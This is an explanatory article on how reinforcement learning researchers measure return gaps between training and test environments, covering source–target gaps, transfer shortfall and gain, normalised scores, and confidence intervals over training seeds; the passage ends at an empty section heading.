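# Measuring return gaps between environments in reinforcement learning

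## What is a return gap between environments, and why measure it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one game or one attempt at a task. An agent that earns a high return in the environment where it trained often earns a much lower one in another environment, even when a person would hardly notice the change. The return gap is the size of the difference between the two returns.

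The Atari game Pong gives a simple example. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other one misses. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents that beat this opponent and made it stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, changing nothing else. People who had practised on ordinary Pong scored higher on the changed game, but nearly every kind of agent went from winning to losing.

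The explanation, which Blüml and colleagues take from earlier work on Pong, is that the agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong the two move together, so the habit works and no score there could have exposed it. Testing the same agent in a second environment shows how far its success depends on peculiarities of the training environment, which the training score can't reveal.

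There is also a practical reason to measure return gaps. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that current agents often need too much experience, or behave too unsafely, to learn in the real world from scratch. Engineers therefore train them largely in simulation or on recorded data, and the agents have to work as soon as they are deployed. In high-stakes uses, an agent may also need an expensive audit, which would probably have to be repeated after any further training, so it is better if the agent works without more training.

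### From reward to expected return

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state includes the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The agent sees only screen images rather than the state itself, so the process is "partially observable".

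A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Given a state, or the observations so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. Training changes the policy, and an experimenter moves the trained policy from one environment to another.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, r_0 + r_1 + r_2 and so on. Since an endless sum may have no finite value, researchers either cut the episode off after a fixed number of steps or discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at t = 2 adds 0.81 to the return. Many experiments use a discount during training but report the undiscounted score, so anyone comparing two returns has to check that both follow the same convention.

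One episode is a matter of luck, because the starting state, the transitions and often the policy itself involve chance. The quantity of interest is therefore the expected return, the average over episodes. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a J and name the environment in the subscript. For a policy π in environment E, with episodes that end at step T,

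J_E(π) = 𝔼[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … + γ^T r_T],

where 𝔼 stands for the average and γ = 1 gives the undiscounted case.

Let J_E(π_F) be the expected return, in environment E, of a policy trained in environment F. In the Pong example, let A be the ordinary game and B the game with the motionless opponent. Then J_A(π_A) is the agent's expected return in the game it was trained on, called its native return, and J_B(π_A) is the same agent's expected return in the changed game. A is the source environment and B is the target. The simplest measure of the gap is J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_A), although several competing formulas have similar names. The symbol π_F omits the learning algorithm, the length of training and the random seed, and changing any of these can give a different policy.

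Zero-shot transfer means testing π_A in B without any further training in B. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) states the current rule that the agent receives no gradient updates during evaluation, so its learned weights don't change. A policy with a memory can still adapt to what happened earlier in the episode, and Kirk and colleagues allow such policies in their definition. For example, a robot that slips on its first step can then tread more carefully without further training.

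### Families of environments

Most studies compare environments that are closely related, such as the levels of one game. The usual formal tool for this is the contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it with a website in mind. Visitors respond differently to the same page depending on their age, location or device, and these facts stay the same throughout a visit. Hallak and colleagues called such a fixed background variable the context, c. Each context picks out one ordinary decision process,

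M(c) = (S, A, P_c, R_c, ρ_c),

so the states and actions are common to the whole family, while the transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on c. The context does not change within an episode.

The context could also be part of the state. Because it never changes during an episode, the enlarged state space would then split into sets of states with no path between them, and Hallak and colleagues thought such a model would generalise less well. Kirk and colleagues do include the context in the state, for formal convenience, and set the probability of moving between contexts to zero. This describes the same situation as keeping the context separate.

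For example, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduces Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI built to measure generalisation. A program generates each level from a number called the level seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Each game is a contextual process whose contexts are the seeds. The experimenter trains the agent on levels from a limited set of seeds and tests it on levels drawn from the full range.

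For a simulated robot, the context is more often a physical quantity. Suppose c is the friction between a walking robot's feet and the floor. The robot has the same joints and motors at every value of c, and it may earn its reward in the same way, for instance by moving forward. But P_c changes, because a push that moves the robot forward on a rough floor makes it slide on a smooth one. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses this setup, with gravity and friction as examples of contexts that change the dynamics while the reward stays fixed. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) adds limb length, payload, motor torque and sensor noise to the list.

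Friction values have a meaningful order, so an experimenter can test whether performance falls as the floor gets smoother. Level seeds have no such order, since seed 500 is not between seeds 499 and 501 in any useful sense. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues want benchmarks to combine generated levels with factors the experimenter can control. With seeds alone, an experimenter can find that an agent fails on new levels but have little idea which feature of the levels caused the failure.

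The environment E in J_E(π) can thus be a single context or a distribution over contexts. If it is a distribution, the expected return is an average over both the contexts drawn from it and the episodes within each context.

A toy problem from Biedenkapp illustrates the notation. The context is 0 or 1, the agent chooses action 0 or 1, and it earns a reward of 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 otherwise. Suppose the episode ends after that one action. An agent trained only in context 0 learns to choose 1, so J_0(π_0) = 1. In context 1 the same choice earns nothing, so J_1(π_0) = 0. The gap is as large as it can be, even though the agent learned its own environment perfectly, because it could not have learned from context 0 what to do in context 1. Training on both contexts helps only if the agent can tell which one it is in. When the two are equally likely, a policy that cannot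 observe the context earns one half on average, whatever it does, while a policy that can observe it can earn 1 in both. So a gap may arise because the agent learned poorly, as seems to happen in Pong, or because it lacked information it needed.

### Three kinds of change

The mildest kind of change is a new level from the same distribution. The experimenter draws separate training and test seeds by the same procedure, as in Procgen, so on average the test levels are no harder or stranger than the training levels. If the agent does worse on the test levels, it has learned something specific to the training levels. This is the closest parallel to ordinary supervised learning, where a model is trained on labelled examples and tested on held-out examples from the same source.

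In the second kind of gap, the distribution of contexts shifts between training and testing. Packer and colleagues built three versions of each of their simulated control tasks. The first keeps the physical parameters at their default values, the second draws them from a range around the defaults, and the third draws them from more extreme values on either side of that range. An agent trained on the second version has to interpolate when tested on that version and extrapolate when tested on the third. Recent work keeps this distinction. The 2026 hypernetwork experiments, for example, use non-overlapping sets of contexts for training, for evaluation within the training distribution and for evaluation outside it. The motionless Pong opponent is also an example of this kind of gap, since the agents trained on a single context and were tested outside it. Another is the move from a simulator to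 a real robot, which Kirk and colleagues treat as one large family with simulated and real contexts.

The third kind is a move to a different environment, with its own observations, actions or rewards. The contextual framework does not fully cover this case, because in the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context may determine everything about an environment except the set of actions, which they assume to be fixed. If the actions differ, J_B(π_A) may have no meaning. A policy that outputs joystick movements, for example, cannot set the torques of a robot arm unless somebody builds a translation between them. Procgen uses the same image size and set of actions for all its games, so a policy trained in one can at least run in another, though not necessarily well. Even when a policy can run in both environments, Kirk and colleagues warn that the size of the gap may be uninformative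 if the reward functions are not comparable. For example, one game may give rewards in the tens and another in the thousands.

The boundary between one kind and the next depends partly on how the experimenter defines the family. A low-friction floor is a fresh sample if the training range included such floors, and a shift otherwise. So a low score is not always a sign of a fault. An agent for warehouse robots that fails on ice has a gap, but this may not be a fault if nobody meant it to work on ice.

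### From one environment to two

That last distinction goes back to a 2011 paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. The paper separated fitting, which means tailoring an algorithm to the range of environments it is meant for, from overfitting, which means tailoring it to the test at the expense of performance across that range. At the time, researchers commonly let an algorithm learn in one benchmark environment and reported the reward it collected there. Whiteson and colleagues objected that a designer with unlimited access to the simulator could keep adjusting the algorithm until it suited that one environment. At the extreme, an "algorithm" with the best policy for a familiar benchmark already written into it would beat every competitor that had to learn.

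This paper was concerned with overfitting by the learning algorithm and the person who designs it. Later work often cites it as an early warning that agents overfit, which is only partly right. The paper considered overfitting of the learned policy to its data "typically not a concern in reinforcement learning", because an agent in a simulator can always generate fresh experience. It proposed drawing environments from a distribution and using some to tune the algorithm and others to test it. In a stricter variant for competitions, the designer would see only a sample of environments and never the distribution.

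Work in 2018 turned to the learned policy, where the earlier reassurance did not hold, because fresh experience gives little protection if it keeps coming from the same few levels. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) generated mazes from random seeds, kept separate pools of seeds for training and testing, and found that agents with the same optimal score in training could differ drastically on the test mazes. They also examined the safeguard then used for Atari games, adding randomness during evaluation, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This randomness disrupts a program that has memorised one fixed sequence of button presses, but it did not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting by agents that had memorised whole mazes.

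In the same month, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that the field tended to "train on the test set", and divided the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into a training set and a test set. Their rules let the agent keep learning for a limited time in each test level, so the benchmark measures fast adaptation more than zero-shot transfer. They did not use transfer between different Atari games because those games may have too little in common for large improvements. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) instead trained agents in the default mode of an Atari game and tested them in the alternative modes that many original cartridges contain, with changes such as faster cars or invisible bricks. The manufacturers had designed these modes decades earlier to entertain people, so no researcher could have tailored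 them to favour a particular result. Packer and colleagues did the equivalent for simulated physics. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) also looked for memorisation in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces instead of button presses, in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*.

The difficulty with Sonic and Atari was that commercial games have a limited number of levels or modes. Generating levels from seeds removes that limit. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game built for the purpose. At the end of 2019, Procgen extended the method to a suite of games that included CoinRun.

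Separate test environments are still not universal. Blüml and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents in traditional benchmarks are typically trained and evaluated in identical environments. In 2026, Biedenkapp wrote that agents typically fail to transfer to settings that differ even slightly from the one they trained in.

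## Which quantity is meant by the gap?

The usual definition is the one that Kirk and colleagues set down in their survey. They split the contexts of one family into a training set and a test set, and subtract the policy's expected return on the test contexts from its expected return on the training contexts:

GenGap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

The formula comes from supervised learning, where the generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Kirk and colleagues swap the two terms because an agent maximises return rather than minimising error, so a positive number still means worse performance on unfamiliar cases. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of subtraction for two single environments, but they call that transfer and keep "generalisation" for sets of environments.

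The source–target gap, J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_A), compares one policy's returns in two environments, a source A and a target B. But researchers also use "gap" for comparisons of two policies in one environment, and the two gaps can have different values.

### Gap, shortfall and gain

Take an invented example with two environments and three agents.

| | Return in A | Return in B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in A | 90 | 60 |
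| Policy trained in B | 70 | 80 |
| Untrained agent | 40 | 20 |

The source–target gap from A to B is 90 − 60 = 30, and from B to A it is 80 − 70 = 10. This is the drop in return an engineer will see when she takes a policy she has measured in one environment and uses it in the other. To measure it, she only has to run the trained policy in both environments, with no further training.

The transfer shortfall, J_B(π_B) − J_B(π_A), is how much less return the transferred policy gets in the target than a policy trained there. From A to B it is 80 − 60 = 20, and from B to A it is 90 − 70 = 20. To measure it, the engineer needs a second training run in the target, preferably with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience. If she can't train in the target, because the robot is fragile or the patients are real, she can't compute the shortfall.

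Theorists who study transfer from simulators to real robots use a stricter version of the shortfall. Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the "sim-to-real gap" as the difference in real-world value between an optimal policy for the real world and the policy trained in simulation. Despite its name, the gap does not include the policy's score in the simulator. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also takes the optimal real-world policy as its reference. No policy can beat an optimal one, so this gap is never negative, whereas the ordinary shortfall is negative whenever the transferred policy beats the one trained in the target. Since nobody knows the optimal policy for a real robot, Chen and Hu prove bounds on the gap instead of measuring it.

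The transfer gain is J_B(π_A) − J_B(π_U), where π_U is the untrained agent. From A to B it is 60 − 20 = 40, and from B to A it is 70 − 40 = 30. It shows whether training in the source helped in the target, and the only extra step is running the untrained agent there. *CORA* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks, includes this comparison as "zero-shot forward transfer", which compares the agent's score on a task before it has trained on that task with random performance.

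For an agent built on a language model, the natural baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. In one of its case studies, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) takes a model trained on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching, and compares it with the base model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Random clicking would be a poor baseline because the base model can already read a product page, and the comparison would credit the training with that ability.

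All three measures are zero-shot, but in an older group of measures the agent keeps learning in the target. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists several. The jumpstart is the improvement in the agent's initial performance in the target, so before the first update it equals the transfer gain. The time to threshold is the amount of learning the agent needs to reach a chosen score. Forward transfer, as *Continual World* (2021) defines it, compares whole learning curves: (AUC − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref), where AUC is the agent's average performance while it trains on the task, scaled from 0 to 1, and AUC_ref is the same average for an agent that started from scratch. Averages of 0.75 and 0.5 give a forward transfer of 0.5. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets a positive value as faster learning than from scratch and a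 negative value as slower learning. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) points out that the score can't exceed 1 but can fall far below zero when the reference is strong. Averages of 0.5 and 0.9 give −4. An agent with no transfer gain can still show positive forward transfer if what it learned in the source helps it learn the new task faster.

### A harder target or a poor transfer?

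The source–target gap mixes two things, and a line of algebra separates them. Add and subtract J_B(π_B), the native return in the target:

J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_A) = [J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_B)] + [J_B(π_B) − J_B(π_A)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two native returns, and the second is the transfer shortfall. In the invented table, the gap from A to B is 30 = 10 + 20, and the gap from B to A is 10 = −10 + 20. In its new environment, each policy scores 20 points less than the policy trained there. The gaps differ only because natively trained agents score 10 points more in A than in B, so a third of the larger gap is unrelated to transfer.

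Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use the same identity for language models trained without reinforcement learning. In their hypothetical example, a model scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in each of two others. Models trained in those two domains would score 80 and 70 there, respectively. The first model's score drops by 15 points in both cases, but in the second domain it still beats the model trained there. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that a large drop from the source score often reflected a harder target domain rather than a failure to generalise.

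The opposite error is easier to miss because the model's score rises when it changes domains. In the same thought experiment, a model trained in the hard domain scores 70 there and 85 in the easiest domain. That is a gain of 15 points, but it is still 5 points below the 90 that a model trained in the easiest domain would score.

In reinforcement learning, the first bracket must be interpreted carefully because a native return depends on more than how hard the environment is. One environment may offer more reward, or the algorithm may have stopped improving too early. Suppose that rewards in B are so rare that the agent trained there reaches only 50 instead of 80. The gap from A to B is still 30, but it now splits into 40 and −10. The negative shortfall means that training in A led to a higher return in B than training in B did, which can happen if the agent discovers useful behaviour more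 easily in A.

A small shortfall can be just as ambiguous. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure the Oracle Performance Gap of language models on four question sets. They train one copy of a model on the training questions and another, the oracle, on the test questions, then test both on the test questions. The gap is the difference in accuracy divided by the oracle's accuracy, so it is a relative shortfall with the test questions as the target. For supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%. For reinforcement learning, it was never much more than 1% in either direction.

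Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets no longer distinguish generalisation from mere fitting. The near-zero values in their baselines seem to cover two different situations. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, the larger model rose from 52% to 75% after training on the training questions, and the oracle, which trained on the test questions, reached 76%. Almost all of that large gain carried over to the test questions. On the MATH set, the smaller model and the oracle both went from 62.2% to 64.6%. The shortfall there could hardly have been large, since even training on the test questions added only 2.4 points. Anyone who reports a near-zero shortfall should therefore report the gain too.

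Averaging over contexts can also hide a shortfall. Chen and colleagues divided MATH into five difficulty levels and trained a specialist on each. The specialists had nearly the same average score, but the best specialist on each level led the average of the others by a margin that grew sharply as the problems got harder.

### When the two environments keep score differently

So far the example has assumed that a point in A is worth the same as a point in B. Suppose instead that the designer of B adds a bonus of 100 at the end of every episode, whatever the agent did, or multiplies all rewards in B by ten. Neither change makes any policy better or worse at its task. These changes affect the measures as follows.

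| Returns in B | Gap A→B | Gap B→A | Shortfall A→B | Shortfall B→A | Gain A→B | Gain B→A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Plus 100 | −70 | 110 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Times 10 | −510 | 730 | 200 | 20 | 400 | 30 |

The bonus makes the gap from A to B negative because the gap subtracts a score in one environment from a score in the other. The shortfall and the gain each compare two scores in the same environment, so the bonus cancels. Multiplication affects both when B is the target, but it never changes their sign. After the multiplication, the shortfalls of 200 and 20 are in different units, so it makes no sense to call one ten times the other.

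This hardly matters when the reward function stays the same, as for the walking robot, but it matters a good deal in drone racing. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that the scale of the reward there varies from task to task, and it measures generalisation without using return. For each unseen track, it multiplies success (whether the drone completed the track) by a score for how well the drone did so, then averages the products. According to the paper, even this average is suitable only for comparing agents on the same set of tracks.

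When rewards are not comparable between environments, Kirk and colleagues allow the gap to be used only to compare algorithms with each other. This works if the environments' rewards differ by a constant, because the constant shifts every algorithm's gap by the same amount. It can fail if they differ in scale. For example, if one agent scores 90 in A and 60 in B, and another scores 70 and 45, the gaps are 30 and 25, so the second agent seems to generalise better. Doubling every reward in B changes the gaps to −30 and −20, which gives the first agent the lower gap. The ranking therefore depends on the units chosen for B, and is arbitrary if that choice was.

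### Ratios and normalised scores

One remedy is to divide instead of subtracting. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, propose the ratio of target return to source return, and the same ratio in decibels:

G_ratio = J_B(π_A) / J_A(π_A),  G_dB = 10 log₁₀ G_ratio.

From A to B the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, which is −1.8 decibels. From B to A it is 70/80, or 0.88, which is −0.6 decibels. Losing half the return is a drop of about 3 decibels and losing nine tenths is a drop of 10, so the logarithm makes severe failures stand out. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested the metrics on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, varying one physical parameter of each body, such as the mass of a pole, from 10% to 200% of its original value. They think the ratio's main advantage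 is in setting requirements, because a buyer can demand that a controller keep at least 95% of its performance after the move without knowing what a point of reward is worth.

Multiplying the returns in both environments by the same constant leaves their ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If every episode in both environments adds a bonus of 100, the ratio from A to B rises from 60/90, or 0.67, to 160/190, or 0.84, though the agent has not improved. In 2009, Taylor and Stone pointed out the same weakness in a ratio of total rewards during learning.

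Negative returns cause worse problems for the ratio. If an agent's return falls from −50 in the source to −100 in the target, the ratio is 2, which looks like a doubling of performance. If it falls from 10 to −10, the ratio is −1, which has no real logarithm. Returns near zero also make the ratio misleading. An agent that scores 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target has a ratio of 10 but may be useless in both.

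Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska therefore require positive returns, and the Control Suite avoids negative rewards. They still had numerical problems near zero on three tasks, and the resulting averages can be misleading. On one of these tasks, catching a ball in a cup, PPO (a standard algorithm for training policies) has an average ratio of 0.20, which suggests a loss of four fifths, but an average of +0.07 in decibels, which suggests no loss. The two figures cannot cover the same episodes, because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, which here is about −7 decibels. Presumably the decibel average leaves out episodes with zero return, since zero has no logarithm.

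*R2R2* (2026), a paper on reusing an agent's past experience, handles negative returns by dividing by an absolute value. Its score is 1 + (S − S_base) / |S_base|, where S is the agent's return and S_base is that of a baseline algorithm. If the baseline scores −50 and the new agent −25, the result is 1.5, which correctly shows an improvement. A plain ratio would give 0.5. However, the size of the score still depends on where zero lies. Adding 60 points to both returns raises the score to 3.5, even though the difference between them is unchanged.

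A more thorough solution fixes both ends of the scale. The experimenter assigns 0 to an untrained agent and 1 to a reference agent, and places the transferred policy between them:

N = [J_B(π_A) − J_B(π_U)] / [J_B(π_B) − J_B(π_U)].

N is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.67, from A to B and (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.60, from B to A. The first value matches the ratio above only by coincidence. Adding 100 to every return in B, or multiplying every return by ten, leaves N unchanged because the constant cancels in each difference and the factor cancels in the division. The numerator is the transfer gain and the denominator is the gain plus the shortfall, so N is the share of the possible improvement that the agent acquired by training elsewhere. *ARROW* (2026) uses this scale for agents that learn several tasks in sequence, where 1 represents an agent trained on one task alone.

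This scale also simplifies the decomposition. Each native policy scores 1 in its own environment, so the difference between native returns is zero and the gap equals the shortfall: 0.33 from A to B and 0.40 from B to A. Both raw shortfalls were 20, but the normalized ones differ because 20 points is a larger share of what there is to learn in A, where even the untrained agent scores 40.

Papers choose different end points for the scale. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the upper one at the theoretical maximum return instead of a trained agent's return. If the maximum in B were 120, the transferred policy would score 0.4 and the native one 0.6. The distance from 0.4 to 1 would then measure more than transfer, because it would include the return that the algorithm misses even when trained in B.

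The score chosen as the bottom of the scale can change the conclusion. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares two choices of zero, the score of a policy that presses buttons at random and the minimum used by Procgen's creators, which comes from a policy trained without seeing the screen. In the game Dodgeball, random play earned 0.47 on new levels and the trained agent earned 1.09, while the blind policy's score is 1.5. The agent had therefore learned something if random play is the zero point, but nothing if the blind policy is.

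Normalised scores also have a near-zero problem. If the reference agent barely beats the untrained one, the denominator is tiny and N can take almost any value. If the reference agent is worse than the untrained one, the sign of N flips. Using a different formula doesn't fix a comparison with a reference agent that learned nothing.

### Why a gap of zero can be bad news

Kirk and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the gap alone can't distinguish a policy that acts at random from a perfect one, whatever units are used. The random policy is likely to have a gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and the perfect policy may have a gap of zero too.

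Strictly, the random policy's gap is zero only when random play earns the same return in both environments. In the invented table, the untrained agent scores 40 in A and 20 in B, a gap of 20. Keshari recommends measuring this random-play return in both environments, which takes minutes, and subtracting it from the trained policy's return. The trained policy scores 50 points above random play in A and 40 above it in B, so its advantage shrinks by only 10 points, although its raw return falls by 30. A constant bonus in one environment cancels out of this adjusted gap.

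Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games, and comparing their scores with the random-play floor changed the interpretation of several results. In CoinRun, the gap was only 0.02. But the agents scored only about 5.7 out of 10 on both sets of levels, compared with roughly 3 for random play, so they had learned little that could fail to carry over.

The gap can grow as agents train, whether or not they get better at new levels. Keshari trained agents on two other games for 8 million steps and then, in a set-up that also ran more copies of the game in parallel, for 25 million. The gap grew from 1.5 to 3.9 in Heist and from about −0.2 to 2.1 in StarPilot. In StarPilot, the return on new levels also rose, from 18 to 28, so the agents with the larger gap were much better at levels they had never seen. In Heist, only the return on training levels rose, from 4.4 to 6.9, while the return on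 new levels stayed at about 3, no better than random play.

Keshari also found that the formula needs to specify how the policy chooses actions. A trained network gives a probability for each action, and the experimenter can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. On new levels of the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.9 with sampling and 0.6 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. Always taking the most probable action also gave a smaller gap, 0.6 against 1.55, even though the agent clearly played worse. Of eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, nine do not explicitly state the rule where they evaluate the agent.

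If a small gap can come from weakness, a method that aims directly at a small gap may produce weak agents, and this has happened. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which Procgen levels an agent should practise on. One strategy favoured levels that are hard to identify from the agent's internal representation, to discourage tricks that work on a single level. It reduced the gap more than any other strategy they tried, but it had the worst test scores. Garcin and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, destroying all the information in the training data would guarantee a gap of zero and make the agent equally bad everywhere.

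Kirk and colleagues nevertheless keep the gap as a second measure. They argue that benchmarks are often very unlike the tasks people ultimately want agents to do, and that the performance of current algorithms varies greatly from task to task. Suppose one agent scores 90 in the source and 60 in the target, and another scores 60 and 55. If the agent will be used in the target, the first is better and its gap of 30 is irrelevant. If the target only stands in for an environment that nobody has been able to test, a cautious user may prefer the second, because its performance has so far stayed close to its training score, although a policy can be steady across two environments and collapse in a third. Kirk and colleagues therefore put return in the target first, measured on benchmarks that resemble the intended use. They use the gap to break ties between algorithms with similar target returns,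 or for users who need assurance about performance more than they need a high average.

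## How is the gap estimated from training runs?

A source–target gap is a property of one policy. Training the same algorithm again with a different seed produces a different policy and usually a different gap, so a claim about the algorithm requires averaging the gap over several training runs.

1. Train the agent in the source environment several times, changing only the training seed.
2. Freeze each policy, so that nothing it has learned can change during the test.
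3. Run each policy for many episodes in the source and many in the target, and average its returns in each.
4. Subtract each policy's target average from its own source average.
5. Average these differences over the seeds, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.

Suppose five agents have average returns of 90 in the source and 60 in the target, the same as the policy trained in A in the earlier table of invented numbers.

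| Training seed | Source return | Target return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 88 | 72 | 16 |
| 3 | 92 | 45 | 47 |
| 4 | 91 | 66 | 25 |
| 5 | 89 | 57 | 32 |
| Mean | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 11.3. Dividing by √5 gives the standard error of their mean, 5.1. With only five differences, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 from Student's t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 30 ± 14, or about 16 to 44.

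So there is good evidence of a gap but only a rough idea of its size. The five runs' target returns range from 45 to 72, but their source returns lie within four points of each other, so the variation can't be detected from training scores alone.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more seeds

The estimate varies for three reasons: the training seeds, the levels in the test, and luck within each episode. Suppose there are K seeds, all tested on the same L levels, with n episodes per level for each policy. Then the variance of the estimated gap is roughly

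σ²_seed / K + σ²_level / L + σ²_episode / (K × L × n).

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the true gap across trained policies, σ_level is its standard deviation across levels, and σ_episode is the noise in a single episode. Extra episodes reduce only the σ_episode term. The formula omits a term that accounts for different policies failing on different levels, which shrinks as K × L grows.

With a single fixed target, the level term disappears. If σ_seed is 10 and σ_episode is 20, five seeds with 100 episodes each give a variance of 100/5 + 400/500 = 20.8 and a standard error of 4.6. Raising the number of episodes to 10,000 per seed reduces the standard error only to 4.5. Ten seeds with 50 episodes each reduce it to 3.3, with the same total number of test episodes as the first design. However, this requires twice as many training runs, which may be impractical for a large model.

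The level term is easy to overlook because the spread between seeds doesn't reflect it. If every policy is tested on the same 15 levels and those levels happen to be hard, all the gaps increase together. An interval calculated from seeds alone therefore applies only to those 15 levels. To generalise to the whole family, the researcher has to sample more levels and include them in the calculation.

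Too few episodes or test items can still mislead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, recalls a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. Repeated testing of one trained policy doesn't measure variation between trained policies, which requires separate training runs. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) gives a language-model agent five attempts at each task on a command-line benchmark and repeats the whole evaluation three times, but warns that the resulting standard deviation covers only a fixed trained checkpoint.

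*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tries to separate variation between training seeds from variation between test episodes on a real robot arm. Its policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the statistical problem is the same. ACT policies trained with four different seeds on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than repeated tests of one policy would. SmolVLA policies trained with four different seeds on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts, and the main difference was whether the arm started moving. The right balance between seeds and episodes therefore depends on the algorithm, and a researcher has to measure both kinds of variation to find it.

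### Paired gaps and unpaired shortfalls

Each difference in the five-seed table is between two scores of the same policy, so the gap is a paired comparison. The variance of a paired difference is the variance of the source scores plus that of the target scores, minus twice their covariance. If policies that score higher in one environment also tend to score higher in the other, the covariance is positive and pairing makes the interval narrower.

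In the example, pairing raises the estimated standard deviation of the differences from 10.3, the value for independent scores, to 11.3, because seeds with higher source scores tend to have lower target scores (the correlation is −0.7). Pairing is still correct because each seed's two scores come from the same policy. An analysis that treated them as independent would be slightly overconfident.

*MLToolBench* (2026) compares a training method called SPICE with ordinary reinforcement learning on the outcome alone, for language-model agents that do machine-learning work. It uses three training seeds for each method and reports success on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. The gaps between these two success rates are 21.2, 21.0 and 19.8 percentage points for the SPICE seeds, with a 95% t-interval of about 19 to 23. For the outcome-only seeds they are 4.0, 4.8 and 5.8, with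 an interval of about 3 to 7. The two methods' gaps clearly differ, though SPICE is also better on the unfamiliar tasks, at 48% against 43%. All six runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so these narrow intervals don't include variation from fine-tuning.

The transfer shortfall compares two separately trained groups. Suppose five agents trained in the target score 82, 78, 80, 84 and 76 there, an average of 80. Subtracting the other group's average of 60 gives a shortfall of 20. Its standard error combines the spread of both groups, √(3.2²/5 + 10.2²/5) = 4.8. The 95% interval is about 8 to 32 by Welch's method, which allows for unequal variances.

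There is little reason to match seed 1 in one group with seed 1 in the other, because the seed number predicts little about a run's score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one Atari algorithm 100 times and then repeated the runs with the same 100 seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was quite small, because calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable. The seed number is unlikely to predict more when the two runs are in different games. Testing both groups on the same target levels and starting states is more useful.

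### What to do with a handful of runs

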